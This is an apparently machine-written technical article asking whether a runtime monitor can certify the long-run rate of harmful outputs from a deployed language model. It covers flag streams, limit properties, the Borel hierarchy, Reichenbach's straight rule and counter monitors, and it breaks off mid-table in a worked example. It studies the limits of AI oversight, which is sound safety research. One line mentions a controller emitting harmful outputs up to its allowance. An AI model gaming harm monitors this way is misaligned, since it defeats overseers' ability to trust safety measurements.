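# Limit monitoring of long-run frequencies: can a monitor certify the asymptotic rate of harmful outputs from a deployed model?

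## The stream of interactions and its long-run rate

Limit monitoring is a technique from runtime verification, the field of computer science concerned with checking systems while they run. A limit monitor reads an unending sequence of events one at a time and, after each event, outputs an estimate of some long-run statistic of the sequence. Any single estimate may be wrong, but the estimates must converge to the right value. Ferrère, Henzinger and Kragl (2019) introduced the idea for statistics such as the most common event in a sequence. The natural statistic for a deployed language model is simpler, namely the fraction of its outputs that a classifier or human reviewer marks as harmful. A developer or regulator may want assurance that this fraction will stay under some ceiling for as long as the model is in service, but the only evidence available is a log of what the model has done so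 far.

### From interactions to a string of 0s and 1s

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) treats a deployed model as a sequential process. Interaction t consists of a prompt with its context, the model's response, and any feedback a user or tool gives afterwards. The analyst computes a score from this record and, if needed, earlier ones. The simplest score is a flag x_t, which equals 1 if the classifier or reviewer marks the output as harmful and 0 otherwise. The sequence of flags, such as 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, ..., is the trace.

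This step discards most of what happened in an interaction. Flags for an insult and for help with a violent crime each add one to the count, so the usual remedy is to keep a separate stream for each kind of harm. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for 20 categories of misbehaviour in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using automated graders on about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four successive models. For GPT-5.4 they report 110.2 flags per 100,000 assistant turns (a turn is one reply) for disallowed sexual content, 63.4 for harassment and 3.7 for unsafe assistance with self-harm. Real flag streams are therefore nearly all zeros, with an average of about 27,000 turns between self-harm flags. Graders also make mistakes, so the rate of flags can differ from the rate of harm.

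A stream also needs a fixed order, because rearranging a sequence with infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s can produce any long-run fraction of 1s. ChatGPT has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and their conversations overlap. Any fixed rule for ordering them will do, such as sorting interactions by when they finish.

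### What counts as one interaction

The choice of unit can change the rate severalfold. Suppose a model has ten conversations, eight with 5 replies each and two with 30 each, for 100 replies in all. A classifier marks five replies as harmful, four in one long conversation and one in a short one. None of the five is the last reply in its conversation. The conversations take place during four agent runs (an agent run is one task that a model carries out over many steps), and the two conversations with marked replies are in different runs.

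| Unit of counting | Units | Flagged units | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Conversation, flagged if any reply is | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Conversation, judged by its last reply | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Agent run, flagged if any reply is | 4 | 2 | 50% |

Whether this log meets a 10% ceiling depends on which row is used. No general rule converts one rate into another. If every conversation had exactly k replies, the share of flagged conversations would lie between the share of flagged replies and k times that share. These bounds can fail when conversations differ in length. For example, if nine conversations have one unflagged reply each and a tenth has 91 replies, all flagged, the rate is 91% by reply and 10% by conversation.

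Published figures show the same kind of gap. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users active in a given week but 0.01% of messages, a ratio of seven. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.15% and 0.03%, a ratio of five. These are signs of distress or dependence in users, not harmful outputs, but the same arithmetic applies. Gizmodo converted the psychosis figures into about 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages a week, out of some 18 billion messages. That is roughly 22 messages per active user but only about three messages with possible signs per affected user, which gives the ratio of seven.

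A second example comes from the benchmark *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tests models against rules on matters such as flattery and pretending to be human, and applies several checks to each conversation. On multi-turn conversations, xAI's Grok-4.7 violated 20.1% of the checks, but violated at least one check in 39% of the conversations. On opening messages alone, the figures were 13.8% and 32.2%. The conversations were chosen to provoke violations, so these figures don't estimate rates in ordinary traffic.

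Xie argues for using the whole interaction trajectory as the unit of analysis, since one turn shapes the next. That suits harms that build up gradually, but a user can reopen a conversation days later, and a 0 that the monitor has already counted may have to become a 1. Someone therefore has to decide when a conversation is closed. Counting by reply avoids this problem, and Williams and colleagues report their rates this way, although their graders label only the final assistant turn of each sampled conversation. A threshold on the rate has no definite meaning until the unit is fixed.

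### The running rate and its limit

After n interactions the running rate is the number of flags so far divided by the number of interactions so far:

r_n = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n) / n.

The long-run rate r is the limit of r_n as n grows, which means that for every margin ε > 0, r_n eventually stays within ε of r. If every hundredth interaction is flagged, the limit is 0.01. If the flagged interactions are those numbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the squares, the limit is 0, although the flags never stop. The first million interactions contain a thousand flags, and the first trillion contain a million. A long-run rate of zero therefore means that harmful outputs become a vanishing share of the total, but their number can still grow without limit.

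The limit may also fail to exist. The next flag can move r_n by at most 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero, but a stream can contain enough of these small steps in the same direction to keep r_n from ever settling down. For example, the flags could come in alternating blocks of 1s and 0s, each block twice as long as the one before: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on.

| Block just completed | Interactions so far | Flags so far | Running rate |
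|---|---|---|---|
| 1 one | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 zeros | 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 4 ones | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 8 zeros | 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 16 ones | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| 32 zeros | 63 | 21 | 0.333 |
| 64 ones | 127 | 85 | 0.669 |

At the end of a block of L ones, the stream contains 2L − 1 interactions and (4L − 1)/3 flags, so the running rate approaches 2/3 as L grows. The next block adds 2L zeros, which brings the total to 4L − 1 interactions with the same number of flags, so the running rate is exactly 1/3. Each block is one interaction longer than all the earlier blocks combined, which is always long enough to reverse the previous change, so the running rate swings between 1/3 and about 2/3 forever.

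Two other quantities exist for every stream, even one like this. The upper limit, or limsup, is the smallest number u such that, for every margin ε > 0, the running rate eventually stays below u + ε. The lower limit, or liminf, is the largest number l such that, for every such margin, the running rate eventually stays above l − ε. For the doubling blocks, they are 2/3 and 1/3. A stream has a long-run rate exactly when the two limits are equal. When they differ, the upper limit is the sensible quantity to compare with a threshold θ, because the threshold is a ceiling. If the upper limit is below θ, the running rate stays below θ from some point on. For the doubling blocks with θ = 0.6, the running rate rises above θ and falls back below it infinitely often.

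Blocks of pure 1s are unrealistic for a language model, but milder variation can also keep the running rate from settling. Suppose a deployment alternates between periods with 10 flags per 100,000 interactions and periods with 40, and each period contains twice as many interactions as the last. The running rate ends up swinging between 20 and 30 per 100,000. If all the periods contained the same number of interactions, it would settle at 25. The alternation prevents settling only because the periods keep growing in proportion to the past. A service whose traffic doubled every season would have such periods without anyone intending it, at least for as long as the growth lasted.

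### Watching one run of a black box

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, contrasts runtime verification with an older technique called model checking. In model checking, the analyst starts from a mathematical description of the system and determines, before the system runs, whether a property holds on every infinite execution the description allows. Runtime verification needs no such description, so it applies even to what Bollig calls a black-box system, one that has no reliable model and can be studied only through its executions. However, it checks only the executions that actually occur.

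Statistical model checking lies between the two. It runs a black box many times and draws conclusions from the sample of runs. Ferrère and colleagues distinguish their setting from this one as well, because in monitoring the observer has only a single execution.

A deployed language model fits that setting, even for the company that built it. The flags depend on both the model's weights and what users type, and the company's engineers have the weights but no mathematical description of what hundreds of millions of people will type next. They also cannot rerun last month with the same users and different random draws. The closest substitute for a second run is the method Williams and colleagues studied, in which a new model regenerates the next reply in real conversations from an older deployment. Because the conversation before that reply is fixed, the method cannot fully reproduce how the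 users and the model would have adapted to each other.

A monitor is a procedure that reads the trace one event at a time and, after each event, outputs a verdict based on the events so far. In the classical form that Bollig describes, the verdict is true, false, or a question mark for "not yet determined". For the property "no error ever occurs", a monitor with no other knowledge of the system outputs the question mark until the first error and false from then on. A verdict can also be a number or an interval. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that follow a single long trace, such as a bank's lending decisions, and after each decision output an interval for the lender's bias with a confidence level. A monitor for harmful outputs could do the same for the rate of flags.

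### The question, and the infinite stream behind it

A monitor can compute the running rate with two counters. The hard question is whether a monitor that has seen only the flags x_1 to x_n can certify that the long-run rate is below θ. The long-run rate means the limit of the running rate or, if there is no limit, its upper limit.

The long-run rate depends on events that have not happened, so the first n flags alone cannot determine it. Every real deployment is finite, and the stream is treated as infinite partly by convention. Servers, operating systems and chat services have no scheduled last event, and computer scientists find it simpler to model their executions as infinite, with an observer who sees a finite beginning, than to build an arbitrary stopping time into every definition.

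A better reason is that a limit can describe the system, whereas a running rate describes only the interactions logged so far. After ten interactions, r_n can only be a multiple of one tenth, whatever the model is like. *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* recounts Alan Hájek's objection that finite frequencies can approximate an irrational probability but never equal it. Anyone who wants to define probability as a frequency is therefore pushed towards the limit of a hypothetical, endless series of trials. Monitoring doesn't need a definition of probability, only a quantity that successive estimates can approach. Ferrère and colleagues get one by assuming that the observed past is representative of the unobserved future. They show that this assumption holds when a connected Markov chain generates the events. Such a chain is a random process with finitely many states, each reachable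 from every other, whose next state depends only on the present one. The running rate then converges with probability 1, and its limit depends on the process rather than on when the observer looked.

A language model's stream of interactions often soon ends or changes. Williams and colleagues sampled the traffic of GPT-5.1 from 12 November to 9 December 2025 and that of its successor, GPT-5.2, from 11 December. Even four weeks can include many interactions. At 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week, a model that handled 1% of them would process 720 million in that time. A limit can be a useful approximation for a stream of that length if the process stays the same throughout. But the long-run rate of GPT-5.1 is then the rate that its flags would have approached if the same model had kept serving the same kind of traffic.

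The alternative is to let the stream continue when one model replaces another, so that the long-run rate describes the service rather than any one model. It is then much harder to argue that the rate converges. For extremist content, Williams and colleagues found 0.1 flags per 100,000 turns with GPT-5, 2.0 with GPT-5.1, 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and 4.6 with GPT-5.4. Keeping to one model does not guarantee a steady rate either. Across their categories, the median week-to-week variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between successive models, although updates to the system prompt (the standing instructions that OpenAI gives the model) and other adjustments confound that comparison.

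## What a finite log can settle about the limit

A finite log alone settles nothing about the long-run rate. If a log of n interactions has k flags and every later output is harmless, the running rate after m more outputs is k/(n + m), which tends to 0 as m grows. If every later output is harmful instead, the running rate is (k + m)/(n + m), which tends to 1. Both streams begin with the same log, so for any threshold θ between 0 and 1, that log is compatible with a long-run rate below θ and with one above it.

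After any finite log, every long-run rate from 0% to 100% is still possible. If each later block of 100 interactions contains 37 flags, for example, the long-run rate is 37% whatever the log contained, because the log becomes a vanishing share of the total. In *The Power of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games*, Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues (2024) call a condition like "the long-run average is below θ" prefix-independent, meaning that adding or deleting a finite beginning never changes whether a stream meets it.

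Later outputs can reverse the running rate of any finite log, though a longer log takes longer to reverse. Suppose the log has 10 flags in a million interactions and the ceiling is 0.1%. Another 991 consecutive flags would lift the running rate above the ceiling, and 999,980 would lift it to 50%. Conversely, after a million flagged outputs, it would take 99 million harmless ones to bring the rate down to 1%. Nobody would expect such continuations from a real model, but an irrevocable verdict has to be right on every stream that begins with the log, and the flags alone don't rule any of them out. Any irrevocable yes or no about the long-run rate is therefore wrong on some continuation.

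### Properties that a finite log can decide

Other properties of a stream allow irrevocable verdicts. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023), in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, explain the difference with an imaginary device called a ghost monitor, which watches a stream and keeps a list of the answers that are still possible. For a yes/no property, the list starts with both "true" and "false", and the monitor deletes an answer as soon as no continuation of the log could make it correct.

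Three standard definitions describe when such deletions happen.

- A property is a *safety* property if every stream that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. "No output ever receives a flag" is an example, since one flag is enough to refute it.
- A property is a *co-safety* property if every stream that satisfies it has a finite beginning that no continuation can spoil. "At least one output receives a flag" is an example.
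- A property is *classically monitorable* if every finite log has some finite extension that settles the question one way or the other. The extension only has to be possible. It need not occur on the stream that the monitor is watching.

| Property | Safety | Co-safety | Classically monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No output ever receives a flag | yes | no | yes |
| At least one output receives a flag | no | yes | yes |
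| Exactly one output receives a flag | no | no | yes |
| The first million outputs receive at most 100 flags | yes | yes | yes |
| The upper limit of the running rate is below 1% | no | no | no |

Classical monitorability is permissive enough to include the property "exactly one flag." A stream with no flags violates the property and a stream with exactly one satisfies it, but no finite log can prove either. The property still counts as monitorable because two flags would refute it, and any finite log can be extended to contain at least two.

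The threshold property fails even this test. Any finite log can continue with all 0s, which satisfies the property, or with all 1s, which violates it. Extending the log doesn't settle the question, because the extended log is also finite and can still continue either way. The property is therefore neither a safety property nor a co-safety property, and the ghost monitor would never rule out either answer.

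Henzinger and Saraç (2021), in *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring*, explain why computer scientists accepted such a weak definition. A stronger one would require the monitor to reach a final verdict on every stream, which is possible only for properties that are both safety and co-safety properties. For streams of 0s and 1s, these are exactly the properties that depend only on a fixed number of initial interactions, like the count over the first million in the table. A developer who wants a checkable promise can make a different one that replaces the limit with a budget of flags.

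### Estimates that converge and bounds that do not

Henzinger and Saraç propose judging a monitor by the whole sequence of its outputs rather than by a final verdict. In their framework, a property assigns a value to each infinite stream, such as its average response time or, here, the upper limit of its running rate of harmful outputs. A verdict function gives the monitor's output for each finite log, and they then compare the sequence of these outputs with the true value.

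A verdict function monitors a value *from below* if the upper limit of its outputs equals the value, and *from above* if the lower limit does. In both cases, individual outputs may lie on either side of the value. A property is universally monitorable if a single verdict function succeeds on every infinite stream.

By this standard, monitoring the rate is easy. The running rate r_n is a verdict function, and the upper limit of its outputs is the quantity being monitored, so r_n universally monitors that quantity from below. If the long-run rate exists, r_n converges to it. Henzinger and Saraç treat average response time the same way, with the moving average as the verdict, but they define average response time as a lower limit, so they monitor it from above.

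The framework also has a weaker, existential version of monitoring, in which the outputs never overshoot in the long run and every finite log has at least one continuation on which they are exactly right. For the long-run rate, a monitor that always outputs 0, whatever the log contains, meets this definition because any log could continue with 0s forever, so only the universal version is useful for monitoring a rate.

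Someone certifying a model would most like a sequence of guaranteed bounds, such as "at most 5%", then "at most 2%", then "at most 1.3%", each permanently valid. For a finite log s, let ν(s) be the least upper bound of the values that continuations of s can still have. As the log grows, ν(s) can only fall or stay the same. Henzinger and Saraç call a property continuous if ν(s) converges to the true value on every stream. They prove that a property has guaranteed upper bounds that keep tightening and converge to its true value exactly when it is continuous.

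If the property is continuous, the monitor can output ν itself. Conversely, suppose a monitor's outputs never rise and always converge to the true value. If its output after s were less than ν(s), some continuation would have a value above that output. The outputs would have to rise to converge to that value, which contradicts the assumption. So each output is at least ν(s). Since ν is also never less than the true value, it lies between the true value and the outputs, and therefore converges to the true value as they do.

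For the long-run rate, the least guaranteed upper bound ν(s) is 1 after every finite log s, because the log could be followed by all 1s. The greatest guaranteed lower bound is 0, because the log could also be followed by all 0s. The guaranteed interval is therefore still [0, 1] after a trillion interactions.

A finite log can bound a discounted count of harm. Suppose interaction t has weight 1/2^t and the count is the total weight of the flagged interactions. After the log 0, 0, 1, the total is 1/8, and all later interactions together can add at most another 1/8, so the final value lies between 0.125 and 0.25. Each new interaction halves the width of this interval, because the weights shrink so quickly. A finite log cannot bound the long-run rate in this way, because the rate does not depend on any finite set of interactions.

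### Strictly below the threshold

A yes/no monitor for the threshold must be allowed to revise its answer, and the difference between requiring "strictly below θ" and "at most θ" then matters.

The upper limit is strictly below θ exactly when, for some margin and from some interaction onwards, the running rate never rises above θ minus that margin. For any fixed margin and starting point, this is a safety property, because a single rate above that bound from that point on refutes it. The full condition therefore holds exactly when at least one of a countable list of safety properties holds. Computer scientists call a condition of this form a persistence property. Bose and colleagues use the same form for the condition that a long-run average's lower limit is strictly above a threshold, and note that reversing the sign of every number converts one condition into the other.

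Henzinger and Saraç prove that a property is a persistence property exactly when some yes/no monitor outputs "no" only finitely often if the property holds and infinitely often if it fails. So if the long-run rate is below the threshold, after some point the monitor outputs only "yes".

The obvious monitor outputs "yes" whenever r_n is below θ and "no" otherwise. It tests whether the running rate stays below θ from some point on, which is slightly different from whether the long-run rate is below θ. Suppose θ is 1% and interactions 200, 300, 400 and so on are flagged. After n interactions there have been fewer than n/100 flags, so the running rate is always below 1% and the monitor always outputs "yes". But the long-run rate is exactly 1%, which is not below the threshold. If interaction 100 is also flagged, the long-run rate is still 1%, but the running rate returns to exactly 1% at every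 hundredth interaction, so the monitor outputs "no" infinitely often.

To repair the rule, the monitor compares the running rate r_n with a working ceiling of θ(1 − 1/m), where m starts at 2, so the ceiling starts at θ/2. The monitor outputs "yes" while r_n is at or below the ceiling. When r_n is above it, the monitor outputs "no" and increases m by 1, which moves the ceiling closer to θ.

Suppose the upper limit is below θ. If the monitor kept outputting "no", the working ceiling would eventually pass the midpoint between the upper limit and θ. But from some point on the running rate stays below that midpoint, so the "no" outputs must stop. Now suppose the upper limit is θ or more. Every working ceiling is strictly below θ, so the running rate always eventually rises above the current ceiling again, and the "no" outputs never stop.

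The two rules give these results for a 1% threshold:

| Interactions with flags | Long-run rate | "No" from the obvious rule | "No" from the working ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 300, … | 1% | at every flag, forever | infinitely often |
| 200, 300, 400, … | 1% | never | at every flag from number 300, forever |
| 1 to 10, then 200, 400, 600, … | 0.5% | last at number 2,000 | last at number 2,001 |

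The rules disagree in the long run only when the upper limit is exactly θ. An unmanaged model would be unlikely to have exactly that limit, but a controller that lets through as many harmful outputs as its allowance permits would bring the rate to θ by design.

Neither rule indicates when its last "no" has passed, and no monitor that meets Henzinger and Saraç's condition has a fixed limit on how many times it withdraws approval. If the log continues with 0s, the monitor must eventually approve, because a stream that ends in all 0s satisfies the property. If the log then switches to 1s, the monitor must eventually withdraw its approval. If this cycle repeats a thousand times and the log then continues with 0s forever, the long-run rate is 0, but the monitor has withdrawn its approval at least a thousand times.

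If the alternation never ends, the argument also shows that no monitor can always settle on the right answer, "yes" or "no". Such a monitor would change its output infinitely often on this stream and so settle on neither. A developer can therefore guarantee settling on only one side of the threshold. A monitor can eventually settle on "yes" whenever the rate is below the threshold, but the same monitor can keep returning to "yes" when the rate is too high.

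### At most the threshold

The requirement that the upper limit be at most θ is harder to monitor than the strict version, even though it also admits streams whose long-run rate is exactly θ. It means that for every margin, however small, there is a point after which the running rate never rises above θ plus that margin. For the strict version, the monitor could search for one suitable margin, but here it has to handle infinitely many, each with its own starting point.

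No yes/no monitor can output "no" only finitely often exactly when the long-run rate of flagged outputs is at most θ. Suppose θ is 1% and the flags start out evenly spaced at a rate of 2%. If that rate continued forever, the condition would fail, so the monitor must eventually output "no". Once it has done so and the running rate is close to 2%, the flags slow to a rate of 1.5%. That is still too high, so the monitor must output "no" again. The flags then slow to 1.25%, and so on, with the excess over 1% halving each time. The running rate converges to 1%, so the condition holds, but the monitor outputs "no" infinitely often.

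The opposite convention, under which the monitor must output "yes" infinitely often exactly when the property holds, also fails. Suppose the log continues with 0s until the monitor outputs "yes", then with 1s until the running rate passes 2%, and repeats this cycle forever. The monitor outputs "yes" infinitely often, but the upper limit of the running rate is at least 2%.

Mathematicians measure this kind of difficulty with the Borel hierarchy, which sorts sets of infinite sequences by how many layers of "for some" and "for all" their definitions need. The lowest level contains the co-safety properties, written Σ⁰₁, and the safety properties, written Π⁰₁. A countable union of Π⁰₁ sets is a Σ⁰₂ set, a countable intersection of Σ⁰₁ sets is a Π⁰₂ set, and higher levels are built the same way. Persistence properties are the Σ⁰₂ sets. "At most θ" is a Π⁰₃ set because it has the form "for every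 margin there is a point after which always".

*Borel complexity of sets of normal numbers via generic points in subshifts* (2018) defines a set as Π⁰₃-complete if it belongs to Π⁰₃ but not to Σ⁰₃. Such a set lies exactly at that level, so no equivalent definition can place it lower. Haseo Ki and Tom Linton proved in *Normal numbers and subsets of N with given densities* (1994) that for every x from 0 to 1, the streams whose long-run rate is exactly x form a Π⁰₃-complete set. The case x = 0 is the threshold property with threshold 0, because a running rate is never negative and so "upper limit at most 0" means the same as "long-run rate 0".

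The usual way to prove such a result is to translate a problem of known difficulty into the new one. Casares, Ohlmann and Vandenhove (2024), in *A positional Π⁰₃-complete objective*, start from infinite sequences of whole numbers in which no number occurs infinitely often, a standard Π⁰₃-complete condition. They replace each sequence with the differences between neighbouring entries, so that the running total of the new sequence tends to infinity exactly when the original meets the condition. The same condition can be translated into flags. With the entries numbered from 0, entry t, with value c, determines a block of 2^t interactions in which every 2^c-th interaction is flagged. If some number d occurs infinitely often, the running rate is at least 1/2^(d+1) at the end of infinitely many blocks, so it does not tend to 0. If no number does, the entries tend to infinity, the flagged share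 of each block tends to 0, and so does the running rate. Anyone who could monitor for a rate of 0 could therefore check, for each of infinitely many numbers, that it occurs only finitely often.

A second translation extends the result from a threshold of 0 to a threshold of 1%. It replaces every 0 in a stream with a block of 100 interactions containing one flag, and every 1 with a block of 100 containing two. If the original running rate is r, the new running rate at the end of the corresponding block is 1% + r/100. The new upper limit is therefore at most 1% exactly when the original long-run rate is 0. Blocks of other sizes extend the result to a threshold at any other fraction below 1.

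The strict and non-strict versions also differ in the theory of infinite games, where two players move a token around a graph and collect a number at each step. According to *Positionality in Σ⁰₂ and a completeness result* (2023), a player who can keep the upper limit of the average strictly below 0 can do so by looking only at the token's current position. If the goal is "at most 0", the current position is not always enough, and a winning player may have to bring the average closer and closer to 0 as the game continues.

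The running rate monitors the upper limit from below, but no numerical verdict function monitors it from above on every stream. The estimates from such a function would eventually stay above any number smaller than the upper limit, and would also come arbitrarily close to the upper limit infinitely often. "The upper limit exceeds θ" would then be a persistence property, because the estimates would eventually stay above θ by some fixed margin. A monitor could output "no" whenever the estimate exceeded θ by a suitably shrinking margin and "yes" otherwise, so it would output "yes" infinitely often exactly when the upper limit is at most θ. No monitor does this, as the alternating stream of 0s and 1s showed. The obstacle disappears when the long-run rate exists, because r_n then converges to it.

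### Reichenbach's defence of the running rate

Philosophers of science discussed using the running rate to estimate its own limit long before runtime verification existed. In *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach describes induction as the assumption that the frequency observed so far will hold approximately however far the series continues. Later philosophers named the resulting rule, which estimates the limit as the frequency observed after n events, the straight rule.

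David Hume objected in the eighteenth century that no logical proof supports such inferences, and that any appeal to their past success already relies on induction. Reichenbach accepts both points but denies that a justification has to show that the conclusion is true. A doctor who says "I do not know whether an operation will save the man, but if anything can, an operation will" has given a good reason to operate. Reichenbach argues that it is likewise enough to show that the straight rule finds the limit if one exists.

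The proof follows from the definition of a limit, since the observed frequency is the quantity that converges. A rule that always adds a fixed amount to the observed frequency is certain to miss the limit. If there is no limit, no rule can find one. Reichenbach compares the situation to fishing in an unexplored part of the sea, where a fisherman may catch nothing but has to cast his net to have any chance.

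Someone who bets that a die will not show a 1 knows that the chance of winning is 5/6. The straight rule gives no such probability for its estimates, so Reichenbach calls each one a "blind posit". It is the best available wager, but it might still be a poor one. The same is true of a monitor that outputs only r_n. If its current estimate is 0.2%, the output doesn't indicate whether the limit is likely to be 0.21% or 40%.

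Many other rules pass the same test, which weakens the defence. Reichenbach points out that the estimate may be the observed frequency r_n plus any correction c_n that tends to 0. For example, a monitor could output 0 for the first trillion interactions and r_n afterwards, and it would converge whenever r_n does. He prefers a correction of zero because it carries "the smallest risk", since an arbitrary correction might delay convergence. But he admits that it might also speed convergence up, and the straight rule doesn't guarantee any particular speed either. Convergence in the limit therefore gives a regulator with a million interactions no reason to trust r_n over the monitor that still outputs 0 at that stage.

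Reichenbach also considers series that converge too late for any human observer to notice. For practical purposes, he says, such a series might as well have no limit. He therefore replaces the mathematical limit with a "practical limit", meaning that the frequency converges sufficiently within the range that people can observe, even if it later drifts away. This suits deployed models, whose streams end after months or years. But a monitor has to assume that a stream has a practical limit and cannot establish it from the log, because a running rate that has been flat for a million interactions might change in the next million.

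His treatment of series without a limit is more useful for monitoring. He calls such a series reducible if it can be split into parts that each have a limit. The deployment that alternates between 10 and 40 flags per 100,000 interactions in ever longer periods is reducible, because the rate settles within each kind of period. A monitor that could tell the two kinds apart could count each separately and report both rates.

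By the time Kevin Kelly wrote *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery*, the defence had, in his words, "almost no philosophical following". *Reichenbach, Russell and the Metaphysics of Induction* attributes this partly to the defence's association with the controversial view that probabilities are frequencies. Monitoring does not depend on that view, but the difficulty about speed remains.

### Kelly's analysis and the role of assumptions

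Kelly describes learning theory as a more successful descendant of Reichenbach's work. It combines Reichenbach's standard of eventual success with tools from logic and the theory of computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* dates this tradition to papers by Hilary Putnam in 1963 and Mark Gold in 1967. In *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996), Kelly asks what kind of success a method of inquiry can achieve for each hypothesis, and matches each kind with a level of the Borel hierarchy.

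*Verification with certainty* means that whenever the hypothesis is true, the method eventually announces that it is true and never retracts the announcement. This is possible for co-safety properties, while *refutation with certainty* is possible for safety properties. *Verification in the limit* lets the method change its answer, provided that it settles on "true" exactly when the hypothesis is true. This is possible for Σ⁰₂ hypotheses, which include "the upper limit is strictly below θ". Kelly and the runtime-verification researchers thus make the same distinction in different terms.

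For Π⁰₃ hypotheses, Kelly describes a weaker kind of success called *gradual verification*. The method outputs a number between 0 and 1 that approaches 1 exactly when the hypothesis is true, but need not reach it. He places the hypothesis that a limiting relative frequency has a given value in this class. "At most θ" can also be gradually verified. After each interaction, the monitor outputs 1 minus the amount by which r_n exceeds θ, or 1 if there is no excess. If the upper limit is at most θ, any excess shrinks to zero and the output tends to 1. If the upper limit is θ + 0.02, the output falls back to about 0.98 infinitely often. Graded outputs therefore work for this hypothesis, although both yes/no conventions failed, but we can conclude nothing firm about the limit from an output of 0.999 today.

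All these classifications assume that any infinite stream is possible. Kelly's approach allows background assumptions that exclude some streams. In his *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, Patrick Suppes quotes Kelly as saying that his stance towards a scientist's assumptions is "to ask whether reliable induction is possible relative to them".

Whether a finite log can show which side of θ the long-run rate of harmful outputs is on depends on what the analyst can assume. If the analyst knows only that the long-run rate exists and is not exactly θ, no finite log is enough, but the rule of approving the model while r_n is below θ will eventually give the right answer and keep giving it. If the analyst also knows how fast the running rate converges, a finite log can be enough. Suppose r_n is never further than 1/√n from the limit. After a million interactions with 2,000 flags,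 the long-run rate must lie between 0.1% and 0.3%, so the monitor can irrevocably approve the model against a threshold of 1%. This verdict is only as reliable as the assumed speed, which no finite log can confirm, though some logs can show it is wrong.

Assumptions about probability are weaker than this. Genin and Kelly (2017) observe in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* that random samples are logically compatible with every statistical hypothesis. If each output independently has a 2% chance of being flagged, a log of 1,000 outputs with no flags is still possible, though its probability is less than two in a billion.

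## How a limit monitor works

A monitor can compute the running rate of flags exactly with two counters, one for flags and one for interactions. Other long-run statistics, such as the most common kind of harm or the account that produces the most flagged outputs, take far more memory if the monitor uses the obvious method of keeping a separate counter for every category or account. Ferrère, Henzinger and Kragl (2020), in *Monitoring Event Frequencies*, introduced limit monitoring to avoid needing so many counters. They show that four counters are enough to converge to the most common event, however many kinds of event there are, if the monitor is allowed to output wrong answers before it converges.

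### Statistics and counters

Ferrère and colleagues define a *statistic* as any function that assigns a value to every finite log. Events in a log come from a finite alphabet, such as the categories a classifier can attach to an output. The *mode* of a log is the event that occurs strictly more often than every other event, so a log with a tie for first place has no mode. The *median* requires ordered events, such as severity grades. It is the grade with fewer than half of the log's events above it and fewer than half below it.

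A *counter monitor* is a machine that computes a statistic. It has finitely many internal states and a fixed number of counters, each holding a whole number. When an event arrives, the machine can compare counters, add 1 to a counter, reset a counter to 0 and change its internal state. Its output depends only on its configuration, which consists of its internal state and counter values.

Such a machine can compute a statistic in two senses:

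- It is a *real-time monitor* of the statistic if its output equals the statistic on every finite log.
- It is a *limit monitor* of the statistic on a given random process if the output converges with probability 1 to a value exactly when the statistic converges with probability 1 to that value.

Every real-time monitor is also a limit monitor, whatever the process. Not every limit monitor is a real-time monitor, because a limit monitor can be wrong for any finite length of time. A limit monitor is defined relative to a random process, so the same machine can succeed on one process and fail on another. Henzinger and Saraç's universal monitors, by contrast, must converge on every possible stream, including those the process would produce with probability 0.

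### Why exact monitoring is expensive

Suppose a classifier sorts flagged outputs into 20 categories and a monitor has to output the exact mode after every event. Harassment leads violence by three events in one log and by five in another, and all other categories are far behind in both. If the next four flagged outputs are all classified as violence, violence becomes the mode of the first log but not of the second. A monitor that was in the same configuration after both logs would give the same output for both after these four events, and be wrong about one of them.

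Two logs can therefore share a configuration only if the gaps between the category counts are the same in both. With three categories a, b and c, the logs "a, a, b, c" and "a" may share one, because a leads b and c by one event in both logs. If there is a fourth category d, they cannot, because a leads d by two events in the longer log and by one in the shorter.

There are (n + 1)¹⁹ logs in which category 1 never occurs and the other 19 categories occur in a fixed order, each between 0 and n times. Category 1 always has a count of zero, so two of these logs with equal gaps would have equal counts. The monitor must therefore end each log in a different configuration. The longest log has 19n events, so a counter that rises by at most 1 per event never exceeds 19n. A monitor with c counters and m internal states can then reach at most m(19n + 1)^c configurations. If c is 18 or less, this number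 grows more slowly than (n + 1)¹⁹, so for large n there are fewer configurations than logs.

In general, a real-time monitor of the mode or median of k kinds of event needs at least k − 1 counters. Ferrère and colleagues give the example of IPv4 internet addresses, of which there are about 4.3 billion.

### A champion and a challenger

The limit monitor for the mode divides the stream into chunks of length 1, 2, 3 and so on. Within each chunk, it counts only two kinds of event, the champion (its current output) and the challenger (the first event of the chunk). If the champion has not occurred strictly more often than the challenger by the end of the chunk, the challenger becomes the new champion. The monitor resets both counts before the next chunk. It uses four counters, two for the counts, one for the length of the current chunk and one for the position within it. Its internal state also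 stores the names of the champion and the challenger.

For a stream of harm categories, the events should be flagged outputs only. Otherwise the mode would simply be "no flag". Suppose the first 15 flagged outputs are as follows, where S stands for sexual content, H for harassment and V for violence, and the bars separate the chunks:

H | S H | V S V | S S H S | H S S V S

The first event makes H the champion. The remaining chunks go as follows.

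| Chunk | Events | Champion | Challenger | Champion's count | Challenger's count | Next champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | S H | H | S | 1 | 1 | S |
| 3 | V S V | S | V | 1 | 2 | V |
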